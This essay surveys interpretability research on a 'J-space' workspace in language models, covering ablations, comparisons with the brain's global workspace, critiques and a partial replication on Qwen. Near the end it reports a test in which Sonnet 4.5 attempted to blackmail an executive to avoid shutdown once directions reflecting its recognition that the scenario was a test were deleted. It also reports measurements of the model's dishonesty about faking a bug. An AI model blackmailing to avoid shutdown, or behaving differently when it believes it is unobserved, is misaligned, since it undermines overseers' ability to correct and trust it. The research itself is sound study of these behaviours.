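Results were similar across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all the tasks, but only some tasks used it. Recording alone would not have revealed this difference. Recordings of a mouse's brain can similarly show a choice signal in an area that doesn't use it.

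The model must have had another source of information about the language when it continued the passage. The swap didn't change the Spanish text, so parts of the model that predict the next word could still respond to it. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes this as two routes for the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for report and flexible reasoning. By contrast, the single unit that made Qwen answer in Chinese changed the language of the output, though the two results come from different models.

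Some information enters the J-space only when a task requires it. Language models track line length so they can break lines in the right place. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with regular line breaks, no line lengths appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there did not move the break. When the model was asked how long the line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the J-space. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. The same swap changed the answer from F to S when the model was asked for the number's first letter.

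### What the model can do without its J-space

Gurnee and colleagues next removed much of the J-space at once by deleting the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, across a range of layers. They kept directions for tokens the model was already likely to output next, since deleting those would have directly impaired its output. They tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks and used an unmodified Haiku 4.5 for comparison.

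Even the heaviest version left scores at or near normal for multiple-choice questions, finding an answer in a passage, picking the odd one out, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and classifying its sentiment. The model's next-token predictions changed much less on ordinary text than on reasoning problems. But accuracy fell to near zero on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as the one about the spider. Scores for analogies, translation, summaries, simple ciphers, sonnets and open-ended trivia fell well below Haiku's.

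Anthropic's summary of the research lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive, which doesn't fit well with the trivia result. In all five tasks where performance held up, the model classifies something or picks an answer from material it has been given. In the tasks where performance fell, it mostly has to produce the answer itself. Part of the difference may therefore depend on whether the model is recognising an answer or generating one, rather than on whether the processing is automatic or flexible.

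Letting the model write out its steps reduced the damage. It did much better on school mathematics problems this way than when it had to answer immediately. This makes sense if the J-space holds intermediate results, because the model can read them back from its own text instead.

Another experiment tested whether the J-space helps the model hold back an obvious response. The researchers gave the model a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Deleting the direction for "France" in the early part of the workspace barely affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake when asked for a different one. Across 63 such prompts, the model relied more on a concept's J-space representation to avoid naming the concept than to name it. Dehaene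 and Naccache compare this with the prefrontal cortex, which helps people override habits.

### Layers, capacity and broadcasting

The J-space works as a workspace in only part of the model. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens shows little that makes sense. Abstract concepts appear from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through, after which the lens mainly shows the next token. The early layers may contain nothing that belongs in a workspace, or the lens may be unable to read them because they are so far from the output.

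Twenty-five active directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because many of them can represent the same category. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of animals, for example, the J-space soon filled with animal words, including some that hadn't appeared yet. When the words were unrelated, the J-space held only about six of the words already read at once across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer. When a list switched from animals to colours, colour words displaced most of the animal words after the model had read just one colour.

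Some contents also compete. Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy a sentence while holding two things in mind. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, often appeared at the same token, at about the rate expected by chance, but a concept and the answer to a sum rarely did. When one was present at a token, the other was there 9 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent in a control. Adding a concept to the task also reduced the share of trials in which the answer to the sum became prominent, from 95 to 72 per cent.

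The model's weights are arranged to spread this content. Within the workspace layers, the ordinary units amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Some attention heads were also unusually good at copying J-space content from one token to later ones. In a separate test, researchers added a concept to the model's activations and asked it to report what it detected. It named the concept 54 per cent of the time. Silencing the top 1 per cent of these heads reduced that to 9 per cent, but changed the most likely next token in ordinary text only 5 per cent of the time. Silencing the same number of random heads didn't reduce the reports.

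### How the J-space compares with the brain's workspace

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark, but they have an interest in the result because the paper applies their theory. They also discussed it with Anthropic for several weeks before publication, and the researchers added some experiments in response. Dehaene and Naccache's list of differences is useful partly because they have reason to welcome the similarities.

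In Dehaene and Naccache's theory, the brain's workspace has its own cells, with long axons suited to broadcasting. The J-space is a set of directions across the same units that carry everything else in the model, so nobody could remove it by cutting out part of the network. Recent recordings suggest that neurons in the prefrontal cortex may also represent several things in overlapping patterns, though Dehaene and Naccache still think evolution probably favoured dedicated cells.

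The brain's workspace can also keep itself active. Loops within the cortex, and between the cortex and the thalamus, can sustain a thought for seconds without new input. A language model has no such loops within the processing of a token, and does nothing when it has no text to process. Two features partly make up for this:

- Successive layers can do some of the work that repeated cycles do in a brain, as when the steps of a sum appear at increasing depths.
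- The model reads its own output, so a conclusion it writes down can affect the early layers when they process the next token.

The second of these carries little information, because each step passes on a single token, whereas a loop in the brain can pass on a whole pattern of activity. But attention gives later tokens access to internal representations from much earlier in the text, so a model has less need to keep something active in order to use it again. People have no equally reliable record of what they were thinking a minute ago.

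The evidence for ignition is incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model artificial inputs that blended the vectors for two countries, such as 60 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the blend. From about the start of the workspace, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply as the blend changed. When the blend was even, which country the activations favoured depended on the sentence.

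This resembles what happens when an image is at the threshold of awareness. But activity outside the J-space eventually became nearly as all-or-none, so the sharpness may be a general property of middle layers and doesn't show that contents compete to enter the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache suggest showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast to see whether the J-space switches on suddenly while earlier activity rises steadily.

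A language model also has no body that occupies a location or feels pleasure or pain, and no lasting episodic memory (memory of particular events). Unlike a person's synapses, its weights do not change after a conversation. The text of the conversation is a temporary record that the model can consult in detail, but it is lost when the conversation ends unless another program saves it.

These results leave open whether a language model is conscious. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that it has something like conscious access, meaning that some information is available for report and reasoning, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that a separate question about experience remains once science has explained such functions in enough detail. In another commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long think the results should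 modestly raise the probability people give to experience in these models, but remain highly uncertain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) accepts the workspace finding but points out that it doesn't establish the recurrent processing that several theories of consciousness require.

### Doubts and replications

Butlin and colleagues separate three claims that people can conflate when they use the word "workspace". The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning, and they find the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form one unified stream, with shared mechanisms for what enters and where it goes. They find the evidence for this suggestive but inconclusive. The strongest claim is that the stream connects separate specialised modules, as in the original theory. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found such modules.

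They worry mainly, about the stream, that the lens might group together representations that have little in common. If it selects directions with large effects on future words, those directions will probably have wide effects inside the model too, even if some work through circuits for arithmetic and others through circuits for stories. The copying heads are evidence against this, but the scores are averages, so the heads might handle only part of the J-space. The lens also depends on the model's vocabulary. It has separate directions for "dog", "Dog" and "chien" but may have none for a concept that takes several tokens to write. The real workspace, if there is one, probably overlaps with the J-space but isn't identical to it.

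The neuroscientist Erik Hoel rejects the comparison altogether. According to axrlab, a newsletter that summarised his criticisms, he argues that the researchers dropped most of the requirements for a global workspace and kept those that naturally go with being reportable. This is a fair complaint about the name, but it is weaker against the experiments on reasoning, because a representation could be reportable without the model needing it to work out how many legs a spider has. Hoel also objects that the Jacobian step isn't inherently meaningful. Gurnee and colleagues agree that the logit lens captures much of the same structure without it, but if anything that makes the structure less likely to be an artefact of one method.

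Another objection, made by izaktait in *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, is that a transformer has no workspace because information never returns to earlier layers, so no single space broadcasts back to the parts that supplied it. Information does move only forwards through the layers while the model processes one token. Attention doesn't change this, because a layer can read only what earlier layers produced at previous tokens. A result that first appears late in the model can reach the early layers only if the model writes it in its output. Whether this rules out a workspace depends on the definition, but it does mean that the J-space passes information mostly forwards, while the brain's workspace would pass it in every direction.

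Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models, had an early copy of the paper and tested its methods on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda considers the existence of some kind of working memory well established, but isn't convinced of every detail and takes no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace. The replication was partial:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
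|---|---|
| Swapping the concept the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Distinct bands of layers | Present, but less clear |
| Intermediate concepts in translation | Replicated |
| Questions with an unspoken step | Swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planning rhymes, and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda suspects that the failures came from mistakes in the setup or from Qwen being a weaker model. The result for questions with an unspoken step is harder to interpret. If swapping "Paris" for another capital works better than swapping "France" for another country, the model may not have used "France" as a step. It could have combined a general idea of Frenchness with the request for a capital. Nanda thinks the questions were too easy to require an intermediate step. Until someone repeats the test with harder questions,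 the best evidence for hidden reasoning through the J-space comes from Anthropic's models.

The team also found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in Qwen's J-space when the model read puns, crossword clues and ambiguous lines of poetry. Pushing the model away from these tokens made it miss more of the jokes. This finding, which was not in the original paper, is preliminary, but it suggests that the J-space may represent what the model needs to work out as well as the facts it has already found.

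Further replications should be easy. Nanda found that a lens averaged over 25 short texts was good enough, and *JLence*, an independent code project, reimplements the method on a single Mac for models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters.

### What decides the contents of the hub

Nobody at Anthropic designed the J-space or trained the models to have one. It was already present in a version trained only to predict text, before the company trained the model to behave as an assistant. This is a clear case of organisation that emerged through learning. Engineers did build the residual stream as a shared channel, but training produced the common set of directions within it that many layers could use.

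The J-space also conflicts with a simple reading of Rumelhart's view that behaviour emerges from many components without a centre, because flexible reasoning in these models depends heavily on a small shared part of their activity. Producing fluent text mostly doesn't depend on that part, so much of the model works as the connectionists would have expected.

But being a hub doesn't make the J-space an executive, however much depends on it. The case for an executive depends on what determines the J-space's contents, and Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't identified that mechanism.

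The text given to the model strongly influences what appears in its J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared at the top. When the prompt didn't mention fruit, such words almost never appeared. This control was crude, because mentioning a concept was nearly as effective as asking the model to focus on it, and telling the model not to think about the concept did little to keep it out. Telling it that the concept was irrelevant worked better.

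By training a model, people can also influence what enters its workspace. Gurnee and colleagues took unfinished tasks, added a question asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. Afterwards, words such as "honestly" and "ethical" appeared more often in its J-space during similar tasks, even when nobody asked it to reflect. On a test of whether it would admit to having faked a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting the directions for those words raised the score to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on them.

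The contents of the J-space can affect which action the model chooses. In one test, the model had to repeat its last choice if the result had made it happy and switch if the result had made it sad. Words for repeating or switching appeared in the J-space before it answered, and swapping them reversed its choice. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs, but it attempted blackmail in 13 after the researchers deleted directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which reflected its recognition that the situation was a test. Nanda points out that the deletion may have worked partly by stopping the model from writing that it was being tested, which would itself affect what it did next.

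An executive would also need to act on the problems it detected, but the model doesn't always act on problems that register in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues made the model begin an answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected, for example in a choice between animal welfare and cheap food. The word "BUT" became prominent in the J-space, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the option. When the forced opening was a factual error, the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

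The attention heads and units that write to the J-space are the best candidates for controlling what enters it. Each responds to the current state of the stream according to its own weights, and there is no sign yet that one group controls the others. Access to the J-space may work like the gates in the model of the prefrontal cortex, where many small parts each control one entry. Researchers could test this by finding components whose activity predicts which concept will enter, then silencing them. If the J-space still filled up but with contents unsuited to the task, those components would be selecting what enters. If only one kind of concept went missing, they would just be supplying that kind of concept.
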